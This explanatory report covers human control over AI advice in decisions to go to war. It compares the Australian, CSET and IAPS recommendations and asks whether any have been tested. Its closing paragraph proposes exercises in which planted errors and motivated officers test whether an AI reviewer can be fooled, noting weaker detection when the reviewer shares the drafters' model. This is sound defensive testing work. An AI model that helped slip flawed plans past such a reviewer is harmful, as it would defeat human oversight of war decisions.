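International commitments focus on human control of nuclear launches. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and a president who launched because of a mistaken AI review would still comply with it. In a 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers advice, but the paper doesn't mention AI. Shanahan notes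 that similar wording was in a draft of the American-led political declaration on military AI but not in the final text.

There is even less guidance for conventional war. Müller and colleagues find that neither the political declaration nor the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, from a series of international summits on military AI, distinguishes decisions to start a war from decisions made during one. Both seem to be written for decisions made during a war.

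### Have the recommendations been tested?

Of the three main sets of recommendations, only the Australian project's deals directly with the decision to go to war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes for military commanders, and the IAPS memo is mostly about targeting.

| | Australian project | CSET | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable | Political and military leaders | Commanders set the limits on use; a responsible AI officer records failures | A named person in the chain of command for each engagement |
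| Main checks | Expert oversight, routine challenge and reviews after errors | Rules for each setting and regular certification of units | Legal review, testing, logs and human review of each target |
| Training | Leaders, analysts, developers and integrators | Operators, with examinations for those in lethal operations | Operators, commanders and technical staff |

CSET's proposals are the most practical but would need the most adaptation. The aide who runs the AI reviewer could take the examination, since a president will not. Certification would have to be repeated whenever the supplier changed the model. CSET's incident records would suit a review office well because they would show which kinds of finding had proved wrong. The IAPS idea of naming one accountable person also transfers easily, provided that the person is accountable for the review and not for the war. Its proposed legal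 review fits less well, because such reviews mainly cover whether a weapon or method is lawful to use in war, not whether starting the war is lawful.

Deeks argues that a government should replace people with machines only if the machines are more accurate, which is the strictest test in the Australian set. A ministry could apply this test to spotting missing caveats by comparing a model with experienced staff officers on the same papers. It could not apply the test to judgements about whether a war will succeed, because there are too few past cases.

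Neither the Australian report nor the IAPS memo describes a trial of its recommendations, and CSET's summary of its report mentions none. Müller and colleagues say that their ten principles for integrators have been "tried and tested in industry, research and teaching", but for decisions on war they apply them only to a hypothetical language model. Some evidence supports individual measures, such as the West Point results on training, but it comes from much simpler tasks.

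A defence ministry could test much of this in exercises at little expense. It could plant 40 errors in a set of invented options papers and give them to two reviewers, one using the drafters' model and one using a different model. If the true detection rates were around 20 and 70 per cent, the first reviewer would find about 8 errors and the second about 28, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The ministry could then repeat the exercise with officers who knew about the reviewer and wanted to get a bad plan past it.
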